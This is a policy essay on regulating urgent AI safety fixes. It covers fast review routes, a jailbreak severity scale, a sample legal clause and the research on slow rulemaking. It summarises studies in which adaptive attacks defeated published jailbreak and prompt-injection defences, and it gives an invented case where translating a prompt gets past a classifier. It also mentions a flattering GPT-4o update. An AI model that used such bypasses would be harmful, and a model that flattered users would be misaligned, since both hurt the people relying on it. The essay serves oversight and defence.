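In *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui and colleagues tested 32 language models on requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Models that refused more of the truly harmful requests generally also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer repairs one of them. But false alarms also rose with Anthropic's own repairs, both in its 2025 trial of rapid retraining and with its new classifier for Fable 5.

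Safety training can also weaken other protections. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2025), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained several small open models on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The models got better at recognising unethical behaviour, but they also became more likely to agree with stereotypes, less truthful and somewhat more likely to leak private information. This training was broad, and a short run aimed at one jailbreak may do less damage. Still, a reviewer who tested only the behaviour the training was meant to improve would have missed all three problems.

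A fix may also work only against the attacks its developer thought of. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These were research defences tested one at a time, and a company that combines several layers should do better. A regulator that repeated the developers' own tests would have caught almost none of these failures, while a few days of attacks designed for the particular fix might have caught most of them.

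### Inputs nobody has measured for AI fixes

No developer appears to have published the share of its released safety fixes that later proved faulty. A company could calculate this fairly easily if it logged each fix and every later correction. Failures inside the company, like the one threat that Sangfor's automated system couldn't close, wouldn't count toward this share, because internal tests exist to stop them from reaching customers.

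There are no data on c either. A regulator could measure it by giving reviewers a set of fixes, some with planted faults, and counting how many of the faulty ones they rejected. The set would need to be fairly large, because if reviewers caught 10 of 20 planted faults, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 72%.

Daily harm, h, is the hardest input to measure. A developer can count how often a jailbreak gets past its safeguards, but it rarely learns what the attacker did with the answer or whether a search engine would have served as well. It can estimate m more easily by comparing successful attacks before and after it applies an interim measure, though the measure will look more effective than it is if attackers move to another company's model. L is hard to measure for the same reasons as h, and it also includes the harm from blocking harmless requests when a fix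 is faulty. d remains unknown until a rule that delays fixes has been in force for a while.

Without these data, it can help to compare L with h directly. Rearranging the condition, review pays when

L / h > ((1 − m) × d) / (p × c).

The left side is the number of days the original flaw would take, without any interim measure, to do as much harm as a faulty fix. Someone who can't put a value on either harm may still be able to estimate that ratio.

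The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful test case, though the inputs here are guesses. The first case is a one-week review of the rollback. The old version had already been in general use, so the assumed chance of a fault is only 1%. If a reviewer would have caught half of such faults, and the emergency prompt edit removed half of the harm, the right side is (0.5 × 7) / (0.01 × 0.5) = 700 days. The review would have been worthwhile only if a faulty rollback could do as much harm as nearly two years of the flattering version.

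The same calculation can be applied to a 30-day review of the retrained model that was to replace the old version. Restoring the old version had stopped nearly all of the harm, so let m be 0.99. Retraining is riskier than a rollback, so let p be 0.2, and keep c at 0.5. The right side is (0.01 × 30) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 3 days. The review would have been worth the delay if a bad replacement could do more harm than three days of the flattering version. The bad update in April had stayed in use for up to five days.

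## Writing a fast route for safety fixes

A good rule needs a slow route for changes like GPT-4o's retrained replacement and a fast one for changes like its rollback, and someone has to decide which fixes qualify for the fast one. For most urgent fixes to hosted models, it is probably best to let the developer file and release the fix at once, keep an interim measure running, and have the regulator test the fix over the next few days. This depends on the regulator catching developers that use the fast route for ordinary upgrades.

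### Six possible routes

| Route | Wait before release | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | None | Interim measures and rollbacks to a reviewed version | The regulator may never hear of a faulty fix |
| Notice after release | None | Emergency prompt edits | The developer writes up the evidence afterwards |
| File-and-go | An hour or two to write the filing | New or retrained classifiers | People use a faulty fix until the review finds the fault |
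| Predetermined change plan | None, if the fix passes the agreed tests | Routine retraining of a classifier | It can't cover a kind of fix nobody foresaw |
| Emergency authorisation of one version | Hours, if a reviewer is available | A retrained main model | Every revised version needs a new decision |
| Silence counts as approval | Up to the deadline | Less urgent changes | The regulator may object just to stop the clock |

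An exemption needs no staff and adds no delay. But if a developer decides alone what qualifies and files nothing, the regulator can't spot misuse or learn how often fixes are faulty. Exemptions make the most sense for steps that are easy to reverse, such as going back to a version the regulator has already reviewed.

Notice after release suits repairs like OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, which staff made late on a Sunday night and could have reported on Monday. But by then a company knows how the fix turned out and can pick the test results that make it look good. A file-and-go route avoids this because the developer has to commit to its evidence before release, which adds about an hour.

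If a fix is approved automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, an overworked regulator can't hold it up indefinitely. The FDA's 30-day notice for changes at medical device factories works this way. The blocking power that Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 would too, if it came with a time limit. But FDA reviewers tend to use most of the time they have, and an official who runs out of time may reject a sound fix to be safe. The deadline for urgent fixes should be set in hours rather than working days, because attackers can use a jailbreak over a weekend.

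### What researchers have proposed for AI

Approval schemes for AI mostly concern new models, but some also cover updates. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts aircraft certification to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A hypothetical federal agency would have to authorise training and later approve release. After release, a developer that planned to fine-tune the model against a newly found threat would notify the agency, which would generally let the service continue. If the change was significant enough, the model would undergo a sample of the safety tests while remaining in use. This is close to a file-and-go route, though the scheme is otherwise strict.

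The same scheme is much stricter about changes made before approval. A developer that fine-tunes its model during the agency's review has to repeat a large sample of the tests it has already done, so the proposal advises against such changes. As a result, a developer that finds a weakness a week before approval might do better to wait and fix it the day after approval.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts about applying FDA-style oversight to AI. It recommends that new models require approval and that developers document planned and foreseeable changes when they first assess a model's risks. A substantial change outside that list would trigger extra checks, such as an outside audit.

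Emergencies are hard to put on such a list. A developer can't predict next month's jailbreak, but it knows roughly how it will respond, by retraining a classifier on new examples and checking what the classifier blocks. A change plan for AI should therefore describe the procedure and the tests, not the attack. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes what such plans could cover under the FDA's 2023 draft recommendations. A company could use one to retrain its model or accept images from new machines, but not to introduce new risks. By analogy, an AI developer's plan could cover retraining a classifier, but not letting the model answer a category of dangerous questions it had previously refused.

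The best argument against releasing fixes before review comes from the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute wants regulators to monitor AI systems actively because, unlike drugs, they change often. But it also finds that the FDA has the most power over a company just before a drug reaches the market, and that both this power and the FDA's record of using it decline sharply afterwards. A regulator that reviews fixes after release gives up that leverage.

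This objection is weaker if the developer will soon need the regulator's approval for its next model. The institute itself lists the FDA's power to refuse future products among the agency's strong deterrents, along with large fines and the loss of certification. So a file-and-go route for fixes may work better under a strict rule for new models than under a lenient one.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) offers a more detailed template for emergency authorisation. It proposes a minimum wait before a company can use a new model for its own work. The developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact weights. Until the wait ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

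In an emergency, the auditor could permit the early release of one named checkpoint, solely to respond to a specific incident. In Wang's example, a model is already causing damage when its developer finishes a patched version that could counter it. A standards body or legislature would later confirm or revoke the permission.

Wang's exception concerns internal use, but a law could apply the same mechanism to public releases. Limiting the permission to one named version prevents a developer from using it for a later upgrade. But a team that retrains a classifier three times in a night would need a new decision each time. A rule could instead give one permission per incident, covering every version the developer files to fix the flaw over the next 72 hours. This would be faster but would give the auditor less control over what is released.

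A fast route also needs reviewers who are available when an urgent fix arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, among five principles for legislation and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who already knows the system could plausibly judge an urgent fix in hours, whereas a newcomer might need that long just to get access.

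Any rule based on a model's age needs an exception like Wang's. She cites an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that companies should do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Read strictly, this rule would let staff use an old model with a known flaw but not the repaired version.

### How severity could decide the route

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. The draft uses four criteria:

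- Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools. The score is low if a weaker, widely available model can do the same thing.
- Breadth measures how many distinct offensive tasks the technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort an attack takes. A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, while a method that needs skill and many retries scores low.
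- Discoverability measures how easily someone could obtain the technique. The score is high if it is already online.

The most severe class would include a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The June 2026 draft had no numerical cut-offs or response times for less severe jailbreaks, so a regulator could not have copied it directly into a rule.

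The criteria can conflict, as they do for Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. The bypass was narrow and, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, but it took very little skill.

A developer that scores the severity of jailbreaks in its own models would exaggerate if a high score brought only a faster route for the fix, and understate the problem if it brought only a tight deadline. Attaching both to a high score makes either distortion less attractive. The table shows one way to do that, with invented classes and times.

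| Severity | Example | Deadline for an interim measure | Route for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Attackers are using the jailbreak to shut down a power grid | Immediately | Release on filing, with outside tests starting the same day |
| High | A public prompt works on the first try for many kinds of attack | 24 hours | Release on filing |
| Moderate | A method needs skill and works for one kind of attack | One week | Change plan, or release after five days unless the regulator objects |
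| Minor | A trick unlocks answers that the developer blocks only as a precaution | None | Next ordinary update |

The scale measures what attackers gain, so it doesn't work for harmful behaviour like GPT-4o's flattery, which gave nobody a new ability. For those cases, a rule would have to account for how many people the behaviour affects, how badly it could hurt them and whether the harm is reversible.

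Whether a more severe jailbreak calls for less review before release depends on how the fix might fail. In the earlier example, one fix in ten is faulty, review catches half of the faulty ones, and the break-even delay is 10 days. A fix that fails does 400 units of harm because the developer has removed the interim measure.

Now make the jailbreak ten times as harmful. Waiting costs 20 units a day instead of 2, but the failed fix also costs 4,000 units instead of 400, so the break-even delay doesn't change:

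(0.1 × 0.5 × 4,000) / 20 = 10 days.

Suppose instead that a faulty fix stops the jailbreak but blocks harmless requests. That loss has nothing to do with how dangerous the jailbreak is, so it stays at 400, and the break-even delay falls to one day:

(0.1 × 0.5 × 400) / 20 = 1 day.

The developer can avoid most of the first kind of loss by keeping the interim measure in place until someone else has tested the fix. If the fix then does not work, people are no worse off than before, and a review before release would have prevented very little.

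### Upgrades labelled as safety fixes

The main danger of a fast route is that developers will use it for ordinary upgrades, which would then reach customers weeks earlier. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers warn that companies could game a system of declared changes. They cite the 737 MAX as a case where a company underreported a change to avoid costs such as retraining pilots.

Even an update that a developer honestly labels a safety fix may add capabilities. Retraining a model to recognise malicious code, for example, may also make it better at writing code. Nearly every new model is safer than the last in some respect, so if the definition covered any change that "improves safety", almost any update would qualify for the fast route. A narrower definition would require a particular flaw, logged before the developer began work on the fix, and would exclude any change not needed to correct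 that flaw. New features ready at the same time would wait for the next ordinary release.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* deals with a similar problem, how to decide what counts as safety research. It proposes that companies set aside a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish all the code and outputs from that share, with limited exceptions. This is meant to avoid the need to judge what qualifies, because companies would have less reason to use the share for capabilities and outsiders could spot flagrant cheating. A developer could hardly publish a jailbreak fix in full on the day of release, because the training examples would help attackers, but it could publish its test results a few months later.

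#### Showing that capabilities did not rise

With a prompt edit or a new classifier, the developer can file a hash showing that the main model's weights are the same as before. If it has retrained the weights, it needs to compare the old and new versions on tests of dangerous abilities, and small tests aren't enough. Suppose both versions solve 40% of 500 hacking tasks. If the two sets of results are independent, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

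1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points.

The new version could therefore be noticeably better at hacking even though the scores are identical. The developer would need about 2,000 tasks to bring the margin down to 3 points. Automated tests could probably run that many in hours, but only if the developer had prepared the tasks before the emergency.

A dishonest developer could also make the new version look weaker than it is. *Certified Safe* recommends testing methods that draw out a model's worst-case behaviour, and suggests that the regulator repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without revealing which ones. It says enforcement would be particularly hard if a developer secretly used a different model from the approved one. Volkswagen did something comparable when it fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests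 but not in normal driving. A hash makes such a substitution easier to detect if inspectors can compare it with the model running on the developer's servers.

#### Limits on a series of fixes

A series of fixes can make a system worse even when each is made in good faith. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines how repeated testing of proposed changes might let a medical AI product deteriorate gradually, a problem known in drug testing as bio-creep. If each new version only has to score within 2 points of the one before, ten fixes can lower the score by 20 points. Bad changes can also pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of them, a developer that submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). The paper proposes approval policies that control the number or proportion of bad approvals over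 the whole series.

A simpler protection is to compare every fix with the last fully reviewed version, as the FDA does for device software. A regulator could also require a full review after, say, ten fast-route fixes. The fast route should stay open during that review so that the eleventh fix doesn't have to wait for it to finish.

#### Audits, rollback and penalties

Audits after release only deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that skipping a 30-day review earns a company $30 million and that auditors catch one mislabelled upgrade in five. The penalty would then have to exceed $150 million for cheating to lose money on average. A regulator would find it hard to impose a penalty that high, and the AI Now Institute observes that many technology firms are so large that fines have become little more than a routine expense.

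Compulsory rollback helps because it removes the upgrade. If the mislabelled release also contained a real fix, rolling it back would bring back the original flaw, so the regulator's order should require the developer to restore the interim measure at the same time.

The regulator could also ban cheating developers from the fast route, but if their real fixes then had to wait in the ordinary queue, much of the harm would fall on their users. A better rule would require an auditor's consent for each urgent fix, with an answer due within a day.

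Wang would also penalise a developer that wrongly claims its model is not covered by the waiting period, though she does not say how large the penalty should be. Honest mistakes should carry much smaller penalties than deliberate ones, or company lawyers will hold back urgent fixes whenever the definition is unclear.

### Tightening and loosening a safeguard

In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, which had been sending nearly every biology question to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users' reports that harmless requests triggered the classifier and that some sessions stopped halfway through a task. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

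There is a good case for giving a change like this a slower route than an emergency block. Nobody is waiting for protection, so a delay only makes the product less useful for a while. A mistake could be very serious, because Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous questions. It reported a fall of about 85% in diversions to the weaker model, but didn't report how many dangerous questions get through, the number a reviewer would most want.

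The main model's hash would not help here, because the weights could be unchanged even though the public could now get answers that it couldn't get in July. A test of whether capabilities have risen therefore has to cover the whole deployed system, with its safeguards switched on.

But slow reviews of every loosened restriction could make developers less cautious at the start. Anthropic launched with a broad block because it expected to narrow the block later, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. If loosening a block always required a long review, a company might start with a narrower one. It might also hesitate to impose a broad block in an emergency because it would need permission to remove it.

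A rule can avoid much of this by using the last reviewed version as a baseline. Once somebody has tested the permanent fix, the developer could remove its emergency block and return to the baseline without asking permission. Loosening a safeguard beyond the baseline would need a review or a change plan. Anthropic's August update would have needed one of these, since Fable 5 had never given the public those answers. A plan agreed at launch could have listed which topics the company was allowed to unblock, which had to stay blocked, and what share of dangerous questions the new classifier had to catch.

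Reopening a service after a pause deserves similar care. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, which appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A sensible rule would let a developer pause a model without approval and require an outside check before it reopens access.

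Many fixes tighten a safeguard in one place and loosen it in another, because retraining a classifier shifts all its decisions a little. The developer should report results separately for each type of dangerous request. If the new version misses noticeably more of any type than the baseline did, the fix should count as a loosening, even if the overall score has improved.

Tightening a safeguard also needs some scrutiny, because it can block legitimate work and may protect the developer's interests as well as the public's. At Fable 5's launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out a safeguard against using Claude to develop competing models, a use Anthropic's terms already prohibited. Unlike the biology block, this safeguard is invisible to the user. The system stays on Fable 5 but makes it less effective, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic estimated that this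 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user who gets a worse answer as a result can't know why or complain about a mistake. A developer should be free to tighten a safeguard at once, but should have to file the change and report how many harmless requests it affects.

### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration. It doesn't come from any bill, and a legislature would need to check its time limits against real cases.

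1. A developer may apply an interim measure, or return to a reviewed version, at any time. It must notify the regulator within 24 hours.
2. A developer may release a safety fix as soon as it has filed a notice with the regulator, if
   - (a) the fix corrects a specific flaw that the developer logged before it began building the fix;
   - (b) the fix adds no feature and makes no change that the flaw does not require;
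   - (c) tests of the whole system show no rise in any listed capability, and no weakening of any listed safeguard, beyond a set margin from the last reviewed version; and
   - (d) the developer can withdraw the fix within 24 hours.
3. The notice must identify the exact version, describe the flaw and include the test results. The regulator must keep it confidential for 90 days.
4. The developer must keep any interim measure in place until the regulator has confirmed the fix, or for seven days after release, whichever is shorter.
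5. Within seven days of release, the regulator must confirm the fix, require changes or order its withdrawal. If the regulator does none of these, the fix may stay in use, but the regulator may still audit it.
6. A developer that withdraws a fix must restore the interim measure.
7. A developer that knowingly or recklessly uses this section for any other change must withdraw that change and pay up to ten times what it gained. For one year, it must obtain an auditor's consent before each release under paragraph 2. The auditor must answer within 24 hours.

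Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a researcher reports a jailbreak of a coding assistant. The case and its numbers are invented.

| Hours after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends in a prompt, already posted online, that gets the assistant to write working attack code on the first try. |
| 2 | Staff on call reproduce the attack, log the flaw and rate it as high severity. |
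| 3 | They send all requests about exploiting software to a weaker model. This stops about 80% of the attacks, along with many harmless requests. |
| 9 | Engineers finish a new classifier. It stops the attack but flags 6% of ordinary debugging requests, so they reject it. |
| 14 | A second classifier stops 99% of the test attacks and flags 1% of debugging requests, close to the old rate. |
| 15 | The developer reports the interim measure and files the notice for the fix, with hashes of the classifier and the unchanged main model. |
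| 16 | It releases the classifier to 5% of users. |
| 20 | It releases the classifier to everyone and keeps the interim measure in place. |
| 63 | On Monday morning, the regulator's tester starts work. |
| 87 | The tester finds that the attack still works if someone translates the prompt into another language. The regulator requires a change. |
| 102 | The developer files and releases a corrected classifier. |
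| 159 | The regulator confirms the fix, and the developer removes the interim measure. |

If the fix had needed approval and the reviewer had worked at the same pace, users would not have had a new classifier until hour 159, nearly six days later than under the clause. In the meantime, about a fifth of the attacks would have got past the interim measure. The classifier that the developer released to everyone at hour 20 was faulty, but it still stopped most of those attacks.

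Paragraph 4 makes a large difference here. If the developer had removed the interim measure at hour 20, anyone who thought of translating the prompt could have used the jailbreak freely for more than three days. Approval before release would have prevented that. But under paragraph 4, security researchers with harmless questions get a weaker model for most of a week, which is why the clause limits the interim measure to seven days.

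The clause would be harder to apply if the developer had retrained the main model. Nobody can list everything that retraining changes, so paragraph 2(b) would be difficult to check and approval would depend mainly on the tests in 2(c). If the developer couldn't finish those tests over the weekend, it would have to rely on the interim measure until they were done. Paragraph 2(d) excludes open-weight releases, since nobody can recall them.

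## Whether the review rule itself can keep up

A fast route for safety fixes depends on definitions, test lists and exemptions that go out of date as models and attacks change. An agency has to revise its rule to update them, and many legal scholars think US agencies have become very slow at this, a problem they call ossification. The evidence is mixed, since agencies often adjust their rules but can take many years over one that powerful companies oppose. Slow rulemaking can delay a safety fix indirectly by leaving an outdated rule in force, though the fix itself only needs a decision about one product.

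### How rulemaking became slow

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally makes a rule by notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, invites public comment and then issues a final rule with a short explanation. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, describes how later requirements made this procedure more burdensome. Congress and successive presidents told agencies to analyse more of their rules' effects, including costs and benefits. The White House also began to review important rules, and now does so both before the agency proposes them and before it makes them final.

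Most supporters of the theory mainly blame the courts. In the 1970s, judges started taking a "hard look" at rules, expecting an agency to explain its reasoning in detail, consider alternatives and justify any change from past policy. An agency can't predict which point will trouble a judge, so it tries to answer every objection in advance. McGarity argues that agencies respond by delaying or abandoning proposals, or by turning to less formal methods that give the public less say. Revising a rule normally takes the same procedure as writing one, so an agency may also leave an old rule unchanged.

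Issuing a rule could take about 17 months, not counting any lawsuit. This assumes that the agency needs four months to write a proposal and another four to answer the comments, and that the White House takes the full 90 days allowed for each of its two reviews. The public also gets 60 days to comment, and most rules can't take effect until 30 days after publication.

The theory's best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) traces how the agency moved from setting safety standards to ordering recalls. *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (Coglianese, 2013) recounts the turning point before disputing their conclusion. In 1972 a federal court upheld most of a rule on airbags and similar devices, but sent it back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely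 enough. The agency lost two other major cases that year. By Mashaw and Harfst's count, the agency issued 90% of its rules before 1974. Courts were much more favorable to recalls, and the number of recalled vehicles rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980.

An AI agency could easily run into the kind of trouble that auto regulators had with crash-test dummies. If a rule required a new safety classifier to pass an attack test, companies could demand details of the test that the agency needed to keep from attackers.

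### What studies of rulemaking have found

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) looked for these effects at the Department of the Interior, whose agencies manage parks, wildlife and public land. It compared proposals made from 1950 to 1975 with those made from 1976 to 1990, about 2,800 in all.

| Measure | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
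| Rules finished within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a final National Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, so although it had become slower, it had clearly not given up on rulemaking. Some of the extra time went into explaining decisions to the public, which may have justified the delay. Fewer than 1% of the rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee could not tell how many controversial rules the department had wanted but never proposed.

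Other large studies also found little ossification. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined rules from all active federal agencies between 1983 and 2006. If anything, extra procedures seemed to speed rules up, though the effect faded or even reversed for older proposals. Officials may work harder on the rules that face the most scrutiny, which would hide some of the delay that procedures cause. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier analysis of 150 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

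Losing in court may also do less damage than the theory suggests. The law professor William Jordan followed 61 cases in which the federal appeals court in Washington sent a rule back to an agency between 1985 and 1995. In all but five, the agency still achieved at least part of its original goal, often by explaining the rule better.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study had measured the wrong period, because much of the work comes before the proposal, when an agency drafts a rule it hopes will survive a lawsuit. In a study of 90 EPA rules, that stage took an average of four years, compared with one and a half years from proposal to final rule. Applying the same ratio to the Interior rules, Pierce estimated that most would have taken six to eight years in all. But that estimate assumes two years between proposal and final rule, and most of the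 Interior rules took less than one. For those rules, the same ratio gives a total of at most about 3.7 years. Even that may be too high, since a change to park rules probably needs less preparation than a limit on toxic air pollution.

Pierce argues more convincingly that ossification affects only controversial rules with high stakes. Agencies issue about 100 of these a year, too few to noticeably change an average over thousands of routine rules. Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically measured how long a large sample of these rules takes, and most of the evidence comes from studies of one or a few. Pierce also cites a 1985 report that EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. That record suggests that the new office in the July text of the FRONTIER Act may miss its 180-day deadline for writing rules, although missed deadlines can also mean that Congress set unrealistic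 ones.

The NHTSA case is also disputed. Coglianese points out that the agency's safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, and that some of the later ones cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The recall figures also include many recalls that manufacturers started themselves. A later article by Mashaw and Harfst, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), agrees that NHTSA returned to rulemaking around 2000, but finds that the new rules mostly required equipment carmakers were already installing, which page counts can't show. An AI agency that worked this way would avoid lawsuits, but the tests it required would follow what the leading companies already did.

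The most useful evidence on whether a review rule could keep up is how agencies have revised their existing rules. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West, McGarity and colleagues, 2017) traced 183 rules in four programmes at EPA, the workplace safety agency OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once, making 462 revisions in total. Only a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. Many were trivial, such as changing "of" to "or" in a table, but OSHA also made a voluntary safety measure compulsory by changing a "should" to a "shall". The count doesn't include useful revisions that agencies never attempted.

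A rule that let officials hold back products from some of the world's richest companies would almost certainly belong in Pierce's high-stakes group. The first version could take years to finish. After that, the agency could probably correct a test or clarify a term fairly quickly, but it would struggle to change which models or fixes needed review.

### Slow rules and slow approvals

None of these studies measures how long a company waits for permission to release a particular product. An agency's speed in writing rules can differ greatly from its speed in dealing with individual products. NHTSA turned to recalls just as its rulemaking stalled. The FDA took 20 months to finalise its guidance on predetermined change plans, while its decisions on individual devices averaged 141 days.

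McGarity's estimate that an average rule might take five years therefore doesn't predict how long a safety fix would wait. The remedies also differ, since hiring more reviewers shortens a queue of fixes but does little for a rule delayed by lawsuits. An agency that approves fixes quickly may still be applying definitions that are ten years old.

### How an outdated rule delays fixes

A review rule that isn't updated can bring in too many changes. If it covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, a growing number of ordinary models will exceed that threshold as computing gets cheaper. In the earlier example, one reviewer could handle 5 changes a week and received 4.8. If the outdated threshold brought in 10% more, 5.28 would arrive each week, and the backlog would grow by about 29 changes over two years. Safety fixes would still wait only about a day and a half if they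 went to the front of the queue. Without priority, they would wait longer every month until somebody changed the rule or hired another reviewer.

The tests listed in a review rule become outdated faster than its thresholds. If a rule requires each repaired model to stay below a fixed score on a set of hacking tests, newer models may exceed that score before anyone repairs them, so even a fix that left their abilities unchanged would fail. A rule that compares the repaired model with the last reviewed version avoids this, but it still needs new tests once models can solve nearly all the old ones.

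Exemptions from review can miss new kinds of safeguard. A rule written in 2024, for example, might have exempted "separate software that filters requests and answers", but some newer safeguards instead read the main model's internal calculations while it works. A lawyer could reasonably doubt that the exemption covered them, so a company might have to seek approval for a better safeguard when it could release a worse one immediately.

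Developers may also avoid useful changes, such as retraining a model, to escape review, much as the agencies McGarity describes avoid notice and comment. Regulators would find this hard to detect because companies would not file notices about fixes they decided not to build.

### Faster ways to change a rule

An agency can skip notice and comment if it has "good cause", meaning that public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Agencies have used this exception for 44% of their less important rules, according to a government audit that Wagner and colleagues cite. An agency could easily justify using it to correct a mistake in a test list. It would also have a good argument for a temporary exemption if an old rule were blocking the fix for a jailbreak already in use. It would find it much harder to justify a sudden extension of review to a new class of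 models. Courts disagree about how much an agency can change under the exception. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to use good cause to repeal rules that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions, so agencies can also use it to remove protections without public debate.

An interim final rule is the agency's version of a file-and-go route, because it takes effect immediately and the agency considers comments afterwards. The agency needs good cause or some other legal authority to skip the earlier comments. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court accepted final rules that followed two sets of interim rules, and it refused to ask whether officials had kept an open mind about the comments. The decision makes this route safer for agencies, but it also makes it easier for them to ignore comments.

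A direct final rule takes effect after a set period unless somebody objects, so it suits changes that nobody opposes. EPA used this method for over 20% of the air pollution revisions that Wagner and colleagues examined. It withdrew one such rule after two objections from industry, and an AI company could similarly object to a change that helped a competitor. EPA sometimes published an ordinary proposal alongside a direct final rule so that an objection would not force it to start again.

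Guidance is quicker still, because an agency can change its interpretation of a rule without notice and comment, as the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). An AI agency could therefore publish examples of fixes that don't count as substantial modifications and update them every month, much as the FDA gives examples of software changes. But guidance can't create an exemption that the law doesn't allow, and a later administration can withdraw it overnight. A cautious company may still ask for a written decision about its own fix.

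A rule can also rely on a technical standard that engineers outside government maintain, but the rule can still fall behind. When a US regulation makes a standard binding by reference, it adopts one particular edition, so the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt the next one. A law can avoid this by letting the agency recognise new editions in a published notice, as the FDA can for medical devices. Standards bodies can also be slow. The aviation software standard DO-178C came out in 2011, 19 years after the version it replaced.

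Sunset dates force a decision by making a rule expire unless the agency renews it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several energy and environmental agencies to add extendable sunset dates, about a year away, to many of their existing rules. A date that close would be risky for AI review, because a busy agency might renew an outdated test list without reading it or let the whole rule lapse by accident. It would be safer to let only the test list expire and keep the duty to report fixes permanent.

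The wording of the statute affects how well any of these methods will work. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but it also recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this by requiring an official to write criteria for substantial modifications. A bill that used the term "substantial modification" without assigning that power would leave more of the definition to judges, who can only rule on cases brought to them.

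Two other decisions from 2024 made revisions riskier. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Court paused an air pollution plan because EPA had probably not adequately answered one concern raised in the comments. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, it let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a rule from 2011, because the six-year limit for suing starts when the rule first harms the company. A review rule might never be safe from challenge, because new AI companies keep forming.

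Executive orders have added further steps. A January 2025 order told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and counted guidance as regulation. Loosening an AI review rule would probably qualify as deregulation, but adding a test might not. A February 2025 order extended White House review to independent agencies, so Congress could no longer expect to avoid that step by setting up an independent AI commission. Kovacs (2018) argues that presidents make more decisions themselves because courts have made rulemaking so slow. The Fable 5 suspension looks like an example, although Congress had not passed an AI review law for any agency to carry out.

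The European Union has a procedure between a new law and an ordinary agency rule. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for its most advanced class of models. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend to six. This is faster than passing a new act, and elected politicians can still block the change.

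### California's yearly review of its definitions

California's S.B. 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. These definitions determine who must comply. The department has to consider new evidence, international standards, and whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them. It then sends its recommendations to the legislature.

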